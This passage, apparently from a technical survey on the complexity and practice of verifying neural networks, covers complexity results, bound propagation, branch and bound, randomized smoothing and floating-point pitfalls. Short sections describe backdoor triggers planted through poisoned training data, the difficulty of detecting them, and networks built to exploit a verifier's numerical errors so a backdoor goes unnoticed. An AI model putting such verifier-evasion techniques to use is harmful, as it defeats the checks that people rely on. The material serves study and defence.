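| (0.8, 0.9) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When every input is 0 or 1, M equals the number of satisfied clauses. Inputs in between can't raise the maximum of M, because rounding every input above 0.5 to 1 and every other input to 0 satisfies at least as many clauses as the value of M before rounding. If a clause is false after rounding, all its literals had the value 0 before rounding, so it added nothing to M. Every other clause added at most 1.

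So for a formula with m clauses, the safety property M ≤ m − 1 holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The four-clause network satisfies M ≤ 3. Without the fourth clause, the property becomes M ≤ 2, and the input (1, 1) is a counterexample because it gives M = 3.

The network has 4n + 2m hidden units for n variables and m clauses, so a program can write it down almost as fast as it reads the formula. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs 1,200 units. Anyone with a verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks could use it to solve 3-SAT quickly, and therefore every other problem in NP.

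Robustness is a special kind of safety property, but verifying it is just as hard. We can show this by classifying an input as "full" if M is at least m − 0.5 and as "short" otherwise. The reference input sets every variable to 0.5 and is "short" because M = 0. If distance means the largest change to any coordinate, the ball of radius 0.5 around this input contains every input with values between 0 and 1, including all the true-or-false choices. The network is therefore robust at the reference input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Wurm (2024) had already proved in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, with a longer proof, that verifying robustness is coNP-complete for this distance.

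Estimating a network's maximum output is still hard in the worst case. ReLU(M − (m − 1)) is 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable and reaches 1 if it is satisfiable, so estimating its maximum to within 0.4 would determine whether the formula is satisfiable. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that estimating the maximum to within any constant factor is also NP-hard.

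Sälzer and Lange prove that finding a counterexample is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. It is also NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1.

### Distance measures and activation functions

The argument that the problem is in coNP uses linear programming, so it works directly when linear constraints describe the ball around the reference input. They do if distance is the largest change to any coordinate or the sum of the absolute changes. Euclidean distance gives a round ball, which no finite set of linear constraints can describe exactly. Wurm suggested in 2024 that such distances would move the problem across a "presumably large gap" into a harder class.

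There is no such jump for Euclidean robustness. Once the pattern is fixed, the violating inputs form a region with flat sides, and the checker only has to compute the distance from this region to the reference input. That is a convex quadratic program, which algorithms can solve exactly in polynomial time. The problem is still coNP-hard. M can't exceed the number of satisfiable clauses at any real input, so a ball large enough to contain all the true-or-false choices works as well as a cube.

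The activation function makes a bigger difference. Without one, the network is a linear formula and verification is in P. With ReLU or any other piecewise linear function, proving safety is in coNP. Wurm notes that for polynomials such as t² and the usual S-shaped functions, finding a counterexample is hard for a class called **∃ℝ**. This class contains every problem that a polynomial-time program can translate into the question of whether some polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution, which includes all of NP. Tarski's procedure decides every problem in ∃ℝ, but a problem can be hard for the class without being in it, and whether verification is decidable for deep sigmoid networks is an open question.

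### Few inputs and many layers

A network with one hidden layer and few inputs is much easier to verify than one might expect from its number of on/off patterns. With two inputs, each ReLU unit switches on or off along a straight line, and n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. For 300 units that is at most 45,151 regions, so almost all of the 2^300 patterns are impossible. The small network's two lines, z = 0 and z = 0.5, are parallel and cut the square into three regions.

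With n units and d inputs, the number of regions grows roughly like n^d. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry give an algorithm that lists the regions and solves linear programs for each one. Its running time is polynomial in n for any fixed d, but exponential in d. With 300 units and five inputs, there can be 20 billion regions, and with 300 or more inputs, all 2^300 patterns can occur.

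A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if it has an algorithm whose running time is a polynomial, with the same exponent for every d, multiplied by a factor that depends only on d. These problems form the class FPT. Verification is probably not in FPT, even for networks with one hidden layer, because Froese and colleagues prove that it is hard for a class called W[1], which researchers generally believe to be larger than FPT. Additional layers make it hard for higher classes in the same series.

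Depth can make even a single input difficult. A layer with two ReLU units can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half by calculating

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5),

which climbs from 0 to 1 and comes back down to 0. Twenty such layers have only 40 units between them, but their output zigzags through 2^20 linear pieces, or more than a million.

Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, encode a 3-SAT formula in a network with one input between 0 and 1 and four units per layer. The input stores truth values as base-4 digits, 1 for true and 3 for false, much as the looped networks that simulate a Turing machine store their symbols. The network reads the digits one at a time and keeps track of which clauses they satisfy.

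Bournez and colleagues begin the network with layers that return 0 only very close to the 2^n inputs that encode truth values. The rest of the network carries this value along and uses it to reject all other inputs.

Finding a counterexample is NP-complete for one-input networks with four units per layer. It is in P for those with one unit per layer, because the output is monotonic and has few linear pieces. Its complexity for two or three units per layer is an open question.

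### Random noise and rounding

The hardness of verification does not depend on exact weights, even though the networks in these proofs look contrived. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows this for a setting in which an adversary chooses a network and then random noise of typical size 2^−11, or about 0.0005, shifts every weight and bias. In this setting, no sound and complete verifier has an average running time that is polynomial for every choice of network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly (NP ⊆ BPP).

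Wurm's network isn't suitable for this proof because its highest output may differ by only 1 between a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable formula, while the effects of the noise add up over all the units. Soltanalian starts from Johan Håstad's stronger theorem that it is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas where all the clauses can be true together from formulas where at most nine tenths of them can.

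This difference grows with the number of clauses m. Soltanalian's network has four ReLU units per clause, and its highest output is at least m/60 above or below the safety threshold, depending on the case. The noise shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average, roughly half of m/60, and changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

The theorem is about the worst network an adversary could choose. Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

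Rounding doesn't make the problem easier either, although it leaves only finitely many inputs. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that finding a counterexample is still NP-complete when the network stores and calculates everything in a fixed number of bits. The counterexample itself can serve as the certificate, because every number in it is short.

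Alsmann and colleagues explain that a 2021 paper by Henzinger and colleagues proves only PSPACE-hardness, and only for a richer language of properties that can refer to individual bits. Some researchers had concluded from the paper that rounding makes the problem PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, and it contains NP. The PSPACE-hardness result applies when the network has exact rational weights and the query specifies the number format separately. If the network is already stored in the number format it runs in, verifying even these richer properties is NP-complete.

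### Backdoors and uncertain weights

Some other questions about networks are no harder than robustness. For example, a bank might need to know whether its credit-risk score can ever fall when a risk factor rises. Wurm shows that checking this is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, so a robustness verifier can answer the question once someone translates it into a robustness query.

Finding a *backdoor* appears harder. An attacker can plant one by tampering with the training data, so that a trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixels, makes the network give the class the attacker wants. A network has a backdoor if *there is* a trigger such that *for all* inputs carrying it, the network gives that class.

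Backdoor detection is the problem of deciding whether there is a trigger that works on all inputs. Wurm proves that it is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ when each pixel in the trigger has finitely many possible values. Σ₂ᴾ contains questions of the form "there is … such that for all …" and is on the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*. NP and coNP, for questions with only "there is" or only "for all", are on the first level. A trigger is short, but checking that it works on all inputs is as hard as proving a safety property.

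For the three-clause formula, suppose the network has two outputs, M and the constant 2.5, and the attacker wants the constant to be larger. The trigger can set only a. If a = 0, the clauses (a or b) and (a or not b) together add at most 1 to M, so M is at most 2 whatever b is, and the trigger works. If a = 1, the trigger doesn't work, because b = 1 gives M = 3.

No method for finding backdoors can always give the right answer using only polynomially many runs of a robustness verifier, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to about its second level. Most complexity theorists think such a collapse is unlikely.

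Some detection methods use gradients to search for triggers and treat pixel values as continuous, which can produce false alarms. Suppose a can only be 0 or 1, and the attacker's class wins whenever M is below 0.5. The clause (a or not a) is true for both values, so M = 1. At a = 0.5, however, both literals have the value 0, so M = 0. A continuous search therefore finds a trigger at 0.5, although neither allowed value is a trigger. Wurm suggests that this could help explain why such methods sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted.

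Uncertainty about the weights can also make verification hard. Radiation or an attacker can change the weights stored in a chip's memory, and analog chips never hold them exactly. Suppose each weight can vary within a small interval, and we want to know whether some combination of weights and input produces a forbidden output. Wurm proves that this problem is ∃ℝ-complete, even for networks without activation functions, which can be verified in polynomial time when the weights are fixed. The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even if the intervals shrink as the network grows.

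When the weights can vary, a network multiplies unknown weights by unknown values, and the product of two unknowns isn't linear. Suppose a fixed input of 1 passes through two connections that share one weight w, which is between 1.4 and 1.5. The output is w², so the property "the output is never 2" fails only when w is √2, which is irrational. If the weights were fixed, every false property would have a counterexample made of short fractions.

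Tarski's procedure still decides these queries, so uncertain weights affect only the running time. Wurm's proof requires some weights to be shared by two connections, as is common in networks for images. The difficulty is unknown if no weights are shared or if only one weight is uncertain.

### What hardness means for decidability

Every NP-complete problem is decidable, because a proof that a problem is in NP also supplies a decision procedure, however slow. The procedure tries every possible certificate up to the length limit and checks each one. For ReLU networks, this means enumerating activation patterns. Problems in coNP, the rest of the polynomial hierarchy, ∃ℝ and PSPACE are also decidable.

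Hardness results describe how worst-case running time grows with instance size across an infinite class of instances. They don't apply to a single network, because a program that prints the right answer for that network would be fast. So it makes no sense to call the verification of one ACAS Xu network NP-complete.

Large networks aren't always hard to verify. Suppose a network encodes a formula with a million clauses, and its maximum output is M. A verifier can prove M ≤ 1,000,000 in one pass, because each clause adds at most 1 to the output. Proving M ≤ 999,999 requires showing that the formula is unsatisfiable, which could take impractically long.

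Hardness also depends on unproved assumptions, such as P ≠ NP. If P = NP, robustness verification has a polynomial-time algorithm. But a proof that P = NP might not include that algorithm, so the algorithm could exist without anyone knowing what it is.

This wouldn't matter for finding counterexamples. In 1973 Leonid Levin described an algorithm, called *universal search*, that is fast if any program is. It runs all possible programs on the query side by side and gives each program of L bits a share of 4^−L of the running time. (There are 2^L programs of length L, so the shares add up to 1.) Whenever a program produces a candidate input, the search runs the network on that input and stops if the input is a counterexample.

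If some L-bit program finds counterexamples in polynomial time, universal search takes at most about 4^L times as long, apart from the time for checking candidates. Since 4^L is the same for every query, the total time is still polynomial. If P = NP, we therefore already know a polynomial-time algorithm for finding counterexamples. It would be useless in practice, because even a 1,000-bit program gives a factor of 4^1000, or about 10^602.

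Universal search never stops if the property is true. We can make it halt by enumerating the activation patterns at the same time, but we may then have to check all 2^n of them if the property is true. If we knew the longest universal search could take to find a counterexample when one exists, we could stop it after that time and answer UNSAT. If P = NP, that time has a polynomial limit, but we would need to know the limit to use it. A proof that P = NP would therefore guarantee that a fast method of proving safety exists, but might not provide one.

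### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, but one could still take far fewer than 2^n steps on formulas with n variables. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, makes the stronger claim that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Assuming ETH, researchers have proved that many known algorithms are close to the best possible.

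In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm for formulas whose clauses have at most k literals, for any fixed k. Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time is

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

according to the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so the time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c > 0. An internal Claude model found another algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, which Anthropic published as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both results have proofs in Lean.

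The refutation removes the support for some lower bounds on verification. Froese and colleagues had proved, assuming ETH, that the exponent in the running time has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs d. Listing the regions, which takes roughly n^d steps for one hidden layer, would then have been close to optimal. Wurm's clause-counting network gave another bound under ETH. It has only 4n + 2m hidden units, and the hardest formulas need only a fixed multiple of n clauses, so no verifier could have handled all networks with k ReLU units in 2^(o(k)) steps. (The notation o(k) means an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of k.)

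| Claim about ReLU networks | Assumption | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No complete verifier always runs in polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Still supported |
| Random noise on the weights doesn't change this | NP ⊄ BPP | Still supported |
| Verification with d inputs isn't fixed-parameter tractable | FPT ≠ W[1] | Still supported, but ETH was one reason to believe the assumption |
| The exponent has to grow in proportion to d | ETH | No longer supported |
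| No verifier takes only 2^(o(k)) steps for k ReLU units | ETH | No longer supported |

NP-completeness itself doesn't depend on ETH, and the new running time is still far from polynomial.

Losing a lower bound doesn't by itself give a faster algorithm. Because finding a counterexample is in NP, a program can translate any query into a 3-SAT formula, but the formula needs variables for every step of checking a pattern, including solving the linear program. If n ReLU units turn into n² variables, the new algorithm takes more than 2^n steps on the formula, so trying all the patterns is faster. The clause-counting networks are an exception, because a program can read the original formula from their weights and run the new algorithm on that.

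Even for those networks, the gain is theoretical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

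## How a verifier reaches an answer

Checking every activation pattern would settle any query about a ReLU network, but practical verifiers usually need far fewer steps. They start by searching for a counterexample. If the search fails, they calculate a bound on the output that holds for every allowed input. If the bound is too loose, they split the query into smaller ones and bound each of those, until they have an answer or run out of time. The leading tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, work roughly this way.

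### Searching for a counterexample

The usual search method is *projected gradient descent*. It starts at a random allowed input and takes a small step in the direction that would bring the output closest to a violation. If the step leaves the allowed set, the method moves back to the nearest allowed input.

A verifier can disprove the false property N ≤ 0.4 by searching for a counterexample from (0.6, 0.4), where N = 0.2. Near this point N equals x1 − x2, so the search should raise x1 and lower x2. A step of 0.5 in each coordinate leads to (1.1, −0.1), which is outside the square. The nearest allowed input is (1, 0), where N = 0.5, so it is a counterexample and the verifier can stop.

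The same search would make no progress from (0.2, 0.7), because both units are off there and small changes to the input don't affect the output. Verifiers therefore restart the search from many points. The designers of one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe used 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each to filter out queries with counterexamples.

For N ≤ 0.6, every restart fails because there is no counterexample. For the spiked network N′, the search would probably fail too, because a step of ordinary size jumps over the spike. A failed search doesn't show which case holds, so the verifier moves on to computing bounds.

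### Bounding the output

The simplest bounds come from *interval arithmetic*, which tracks the lowest and highest values each unit could have. In the small network, z lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit returns something between 0 and 1. The second unit receives a value between −1.5 and 0.5 and returns something between 0 and 0.5. N is the first output minus the second, so it is at most 1 − 0 = 1.

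This doesn't prove N ≤ 0.6. The bound is loose because it combines the first unit's highest output, which needs z = 1, with the second unit's lowest, which needs z ≤ 0.5. The looseness grows quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, used intervals for some intermediate bounds in a six-layer digit classifier, and the final bounds changed by more than 700.

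The *triangle relaxation* keeps track of how each unit's output depends on its input. Suppose a ReLU unit's input t lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Its output a then satisfies

a ≥ 0, a ≥ t, and a ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

These conditions enclose a triangle on a graph of a against t, and the true ReLU function forms two of its sides. All three conditions are linear, so a linear program can find the highest output they allow. A unit whose input can't change sign needs no relaxation, because it is either always on or always off.

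For the first unit of the small network, l = −1 and u = 1, so its output is at most (z + 1)/2. The second unit's output is at least 0 and at least z − 0.5. Therefore

N ≤ (z + 1)/2 − max(0, z − 0.5).

The right-hand side rises to 0.75 at z = 0.5 and then falls. This new bound is tighter than 1 but still not tight enough.

Linear programs are slow for large networks. *Bound propagation* methods such as CROWN replace the two lower sides of the triangle with a single line, a ≥ λt, where λ is any number between 0 and 1. The whole bound then becomes one linear formula in the inputs, and its maximum over a box is easy to calculate. In the small network the formula is

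N ≤ (z + 1)/2 − λ(z − 0.5).

Setting λ = 0 gives a bound of 1, and λ = 1 gives 1.5. With λ = 0.5, the z terms cancel and the bound is 0.75, as good as the linear program's. The α-CROWN method adjusts these slopes automatically, one for each unit whose input can change sign. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the method can stop at any time.

### Splitting the query

*Branch and bound* divides a query into cases when the bounds don't settle it. The first unit of the small network is on for some inputs and off for others, so the verifier splits on the sign of z and considers each case separately.

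- If z ≤ 0, both units are off and the bound is 0.
- If z ≥ 0, the first unit returns exactly z and the second returns at least z − 0.5, so N ≤ z − (z − 0.5) = 0.5.

The two cases cover the whole square and neither bound exceeds 0.6. The verifier answers UNSAT, which proves N ≤ 0.6.

With intervals alone, this split would not have helped, because the bound for z ≥ 0 would still be 1. Intervals can prove the property if the verifier cuts the square into 400 smaller squares with sides of 0.05. Tighter bounds take longer to calculate but require much less splitting.

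The same procedure refutes N ≤ 0.4 even if the first search found no counterexample. The bound of 0.5 for z ≥ 0 is above 0.4, so the verifier also splits on the second unit and finds a counterexample such as (0.5, 0).

Bound propagation needs an adjustment to make full use of a split. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that the method bounds each unit independently and can't carry a condition such as z ≥ 0 through the calculation. Suppose we want to prove N ≥ −0.1. In the case z ≥ 0, the triangle relaxation shows that the second unit returns at most z/2, so N ≥ z/2. But z/2 can be as low as −0.5 over the whole square, so this bound doesn't prove the property unless the calculation also uses z ≥ 0.

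The β-CROWN method subtracts a multiple of the condition, giving N ≥ z/2 − βz for some β ≥ 0. This bound still holds wherever z ≥ 0, because the subtraction never raises the right-hand side there. With β = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, which proves the property for this case. The method sets β and the slopes together. It can also bound thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor (GPU). In a test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, ten rounds covered 49,888 subproblems.

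Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, shows how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple runs the gradient search and α-CROWN, then stops without splitting. On the 2026 competition's 200 queries about CIFAR-100 image classifiers, both tools found 33 counterexamples, but SuperSimple proved no properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The designers of this query set had removed the queries that plain CROWN could prove. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so splitting was hardly needed there.

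### What each outcome allows us to claim

A run can end in four ways. The table assumes that the verifier is sound.

| Outcome | What we can claim |
|---|---|
| Holds (UNSAT) | Every allowed input gives an allowed output. |
| Violated (SAT), with a counterexample | The property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the counterexample. |
| Unknown | This method could neither prove nor refute the property. |
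| Timeout | This method did not finish within the time limit on this computer. |

An answer of "unknown" means that the verifier's bound was too loose to decide the property, so it isn't evidence of danger or safety. For example, a verifier that stops at the triangle bound of 0.75 answers "unknown" for both N ≤ 0.6 and N ≤ 0.4, although only the first is true.

An inconclusive run may still have proved something useful. For example, a run that finds an upper bound of 0.75 has proved N ≤ 0.75, which might be enough for some purposes. A branch-and-bound run that times out has proved the property for every subproblem it closed.

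Timeouts can leave uncertainty about how many inputs a network handles safely. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on a CIFAR-10 image classifier, with 10,000 images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier proved that the network classified 60.28 percent of the images correctly under every allowed change, and it timed out on 14.33 percent. The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 60 to 75 percent.

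### Complete methods

The first complete verifiers encoded the whole network exactly and passed it to a constraint solver. *Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solvers combine reasoning about logical cases with reasoning about numbers. Reluplex, an SMT solver built for ReLU networks, lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it solves the linear constraints, then repairs them one at a time.

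Suppose Reluplex is looking for an input with N ≥ 0.6, and its current assignment has z = 0 and unit outputs of 0.6 and 0. The first unit should return 0 at z = 0, so the solver raises z to 0.6. At that value the second unit should return 0.1, and correcting its output lowers N to 0.5. To bring N back to 0.6, the solver has to raise the first unit's output to 0.7 and z with it, which makes the second unit's output wrong again. Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain that when the number of attempted repairs to a unit passes a threshold, Reluplex splits that unit into its "on" and "off" cases. This avoids splitting units that need few or no repairs.

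NeuralSAT, a newer tool, also records combinations of unit states it has found to be impossible. In the small network, the first unit can't be off while the second is on. In a larger network, recording one such pair rules out a quarter of all activation patterns.

*Mixed-integer linear programming* (MILP) adds a variable δ for each unit that can be on or off, and requires it to be 0 or 1. For the first unit of the small network, the constraints are

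0 ≤ a ≤ δ and z ≤ a ≤ z + 1 − δ.

The constraints force the ReLU unit's output a to be 0 when δ = 0 and to equal its input z when δ = 1, so they describe the unit exactly. A general-purpose solver then searches for values of all the variables that satisfy the constraints but violate the property.

MILP solvers typically start by letting δ be a fraction. The constraints then allow a to be as large as (z + 1)/2, which is the triangle relaxation again. The solver then branches to force δ to be 0 or 1. SMT solving, MILP and branch and bound therefore differ mainly in how they calculate bounds and choose what to split. Many verifiers combine them. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can pass its bounds to a MILP solver, which works much faster when the ranges of the units are narrow.

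All these methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Incomplete methods avoid this by limiting the work they do and sometimes returning "unknown". *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete.

### Semidefinite relaxation

Intervals and triangles treat each unit separately, which can give very loose bounds. Suppose 100 ReLU units each receive a separate input, and the squares of the inputs add up to at most 1. A ReLU output is never larger in absolute value than its input, so the squares of the outputs also add up to at most 1, and the outputs themselves add up to at most 10. But any single input can be anywhere between −1 and 1, so the triangle relaxation only limits the output of a unit with input x to at most (x + 1)/2. The inputs add up to at most 10, so the resulting bound on the total output is (10 + 100)/2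 = 55.

*Semidefinite relaxation* keeps track of products between values. A ReLU unit with input t and output a satisfies a ≥ 0, a ≥ t and a(a − t) = 0. The last equation contains products, so a linear program can't include it. A semidefinite program replaces each product with a new variable, arranges these variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be *positive semidefinite*, a condition that every matrix of actual products meets. In the example with 100 units, the relaxation gives the exact limit of 10.

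The matrix has an entry for every pair of values, and the running time grows with the cube of the network's size. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to derive a bound that needs only one extra parameter per layer and fits into ordinary bound propagation. They proved that, for n units, this bound can be up to √n times tighter than bounds on separate units, and they used it on networks with up to 65,000 units and 2.47 million parameters.

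*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) develops this method further. On some benchmarks, its bounds without splitting did better than strong verifiers that use branch and bound. The bounds are still incomplete, but a branch-and-bound verifier can use them in place of its own.

### Why splitting on ReLU units has to end

Each split fixes one ReLU unit as on or off, so a network with n ReLU units allows at most n splits in a row, and the process must end. Each final case is a single activation pattern, on which the network is linear, so one linear program settles it. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) uses this linearity to check ReLU networks one linear region at a time.

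A sigmoid unit has no on and off states, so the verifier cuts the input region into smaller pieces instead. If the maximum output exactly equals the limit, as with σ(z) + σ(−z) ≤ 1, the verifier may keep cutting forever.

Even on a ReLU network, a verifier that splits only the inputs may never finish. The property N ≤ 0.5 is true but has no margin. On a small square where z runs from a to b, both above 0.5, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of b − (a − 0.5), or 0.5 + (b − a), which is above 0.5 however small the square is. Splitting on the two ReLU units proves the property immediately. The guarantee that the process ends depends on splitting the units and solving each final case exactly.

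Splitting the inputs is still a good choice when there are few of them. Cutting each of two inputs into 20 parts gives 400 pieces, but doing the same to the 784 pixels of a small image would give 20^784. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs for small problems and ReLU units for larger ones.

### Statistical certificates

*Randomized smoothing* gives a different kind of guarantee. It builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to output when random noise is added to x. The noise in each coordinate is independent and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

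Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f returns the top class with probability at least p, where p is more than one half, then g gives the same class for every input within a Euclidean distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most s, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64.

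The proof bounds how quickly the top class can lose probability as x moves. The probability falls fastest when f has a straight boundary at right angles to the movement. Even then, after a movement of length d, the top class has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. In the example, a movement of 0.5 lowers the probability from 0.9 to about 0.61 at worst. No larger radius can be guaranteed if all we know about f is p.

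Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the standard procedure, CERTIFY, which first draws noisy copies of x to guess the top class, then draws more to calculate a lower bound on p. The user chooses a failure probability α, such as 0.001. According to *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020), the procedure then returns a wrong certificate with probability at most α. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that the procedure gives no radius if the lower bound is under one half.

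The failure probability α limits the chance that unlucky samples produce a wrong certificate. It is not a fraction of the inputs within the radius. With α = 0.001, someone who certifies 1,000 images will get at most one wrong certificate on average. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 samples give the same class, the lower bound on p is only about 0.993, so with σ = 0.5 the radius can't be more than about 1.23.

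The certificate applies to g and guarantees very little about f. Suppose f labels an input "high" if the spiked network's output N′ is above 0.6, and "normal" otherwise. At (0.55, 0), f returns "high". With σ = 0.5, the noise nearly always moves the input off the spike, so f returns "normal" on the noisy input with probability 0.994. The smoothed classifier g therefore returns "normal" everywhere within about 1.27 of this point, which includes the whole square. The certificate is correct, but anyone who runs f instead of g still gets "high" at (0.55, 0).

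Smoothing works when f is any program of any size. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, when no other certified method could handle networks of the size used for it. The best smoothed classifier for changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5 was provably correct on 49 percent of test images. For changes up to 3, the best classifier used four times as much noise and was provably correct on 12 percent.

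Some tools report the result of sampling in the same format as a proof. SobolBox, a 2026 competition entry, searches for the highest and lowest outputs and answers "unsat" if all the ones it finds are allowed. Its author describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", which makes them closer to a very thorough test than to a verification.

### How large a network can be

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no exact method had been shown to work on networks with more than about 100,000 units. The limit is now much higher. The table gives results for α,β-CROWN from the 2026 competition, which set a time limit for every query.

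| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 queries decided |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 decided |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 decided |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 decided |
| VGGNet16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 decided |

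The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The flight controller is tiny, but only one other tool, Vibecheck, proved any of its true properties. VGGNet16 is 500,000 times larger, and four tools proved at least 15 of its 18 properties. Some of those properties allow changes to only a single pixel.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to bound because they multiply values together. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries about them, but the designers had removed most queries with counterexamples, so this benchmark might not expose a verifier that wrongly reports that a property holds.

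The difficulty of verification also depends on the kind of property. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies that a classifier's answer stays the same when a few pixels change by any amount. There are about 80 million ways to choose three pixels out of 784. The largest networks in the method's tests have thousands of units.

Memory often limits what a verifier can handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that for a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the adjustable slopes for thousands of subproblems took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Without splitting the problem, they could calculate CROWN bounds for a much larger network, with a single hidden layer and more than a billion weights. Dividing that work between two GPUs halved the memory each needed.

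For language models, even stating a useful set of inputs is difficult. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers properties that must hold for every text up to a given length. In the worst case, a verifier that can only run the model would have to try every such text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. The paper concludes that practical verification needs sets of texts with enough structure for a verifier to handle many texts at once.

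## Whether the answer holds for the network that is deployed

Most neural network verifiers assume that the network computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network is a computer program that rounds nearly every number it computes. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT among the tools that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

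Rounding can therefore cause two errors. The verifier's rounding may lead it to a wrong answer about the exact network. Even if that answer is right, the deployed program may behave differently from the exact network because of its own rounding.

### One set of weights, several programs

The usual number format for neural networks is 32-bit floating point, or float32, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. From 16,777,216 (which is 2^24) up to twice that, it can represent only even numbers. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 falls halfway between two of them and rounds back to 16,777,216, so

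(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0.

If the program subtracts first, it gets

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1,

which is the exact answer. In 64-bit floating point, or float64, both orders give 1.

A unit in a large network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and the weights don't determine the order of addition. That order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the program handles at once. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out that ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, doesn't fix the order either. As a result, two reasonable implementations of the same weights can give different outputs.

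The difference rarely matters when a property holds by a wide margin. The small network satisfies N ≤ 0.6 by a margin of 0.1, and its float32 version makes errors of less than a millionth. But suppose the network again classifies inputs as "high" where N ≥ 0.25, and take (0.9, 0) as the reference input. In exact arithmetic, the class stays the same as long as each coordinate changes by at most 0.325. The extreme case is (0.575, 0.325), where N is exactly 0.25.

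Neither coordinate has an exact binary form. A float32 program rounds both down by the same amount, gets N = 0.25 and outputs "high". A float64 program rounds the first down and the second up, gets 0.24999999999999994 and wrongly outputs "low", even though its format is more precise.

Rounding can also change the shape of an activation function. The exact softsign function, t/(1 + |t|), never falls as t rises. In float32, softsign(15) is 0.9375, but at an input about 0.000003 higher the result is 0.93749994.

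### Networks built to mislead verifiers

The first known false certificates came from boundary cases like (0.575, 0.325). In 2021, Jia and Rinard searched for inputs almost exactly ε away from a decision boundary. Murray recounts that complete verifiers certified the network as robust at such inputs, although the running program classified a nearby input differently.

Also in 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in a complete verifier's mixed-integer solver to build networks with a backdoor that the verifier failed to detect. A verifier can avoid this kind of mistake by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which makes its answers correct for the exact network.

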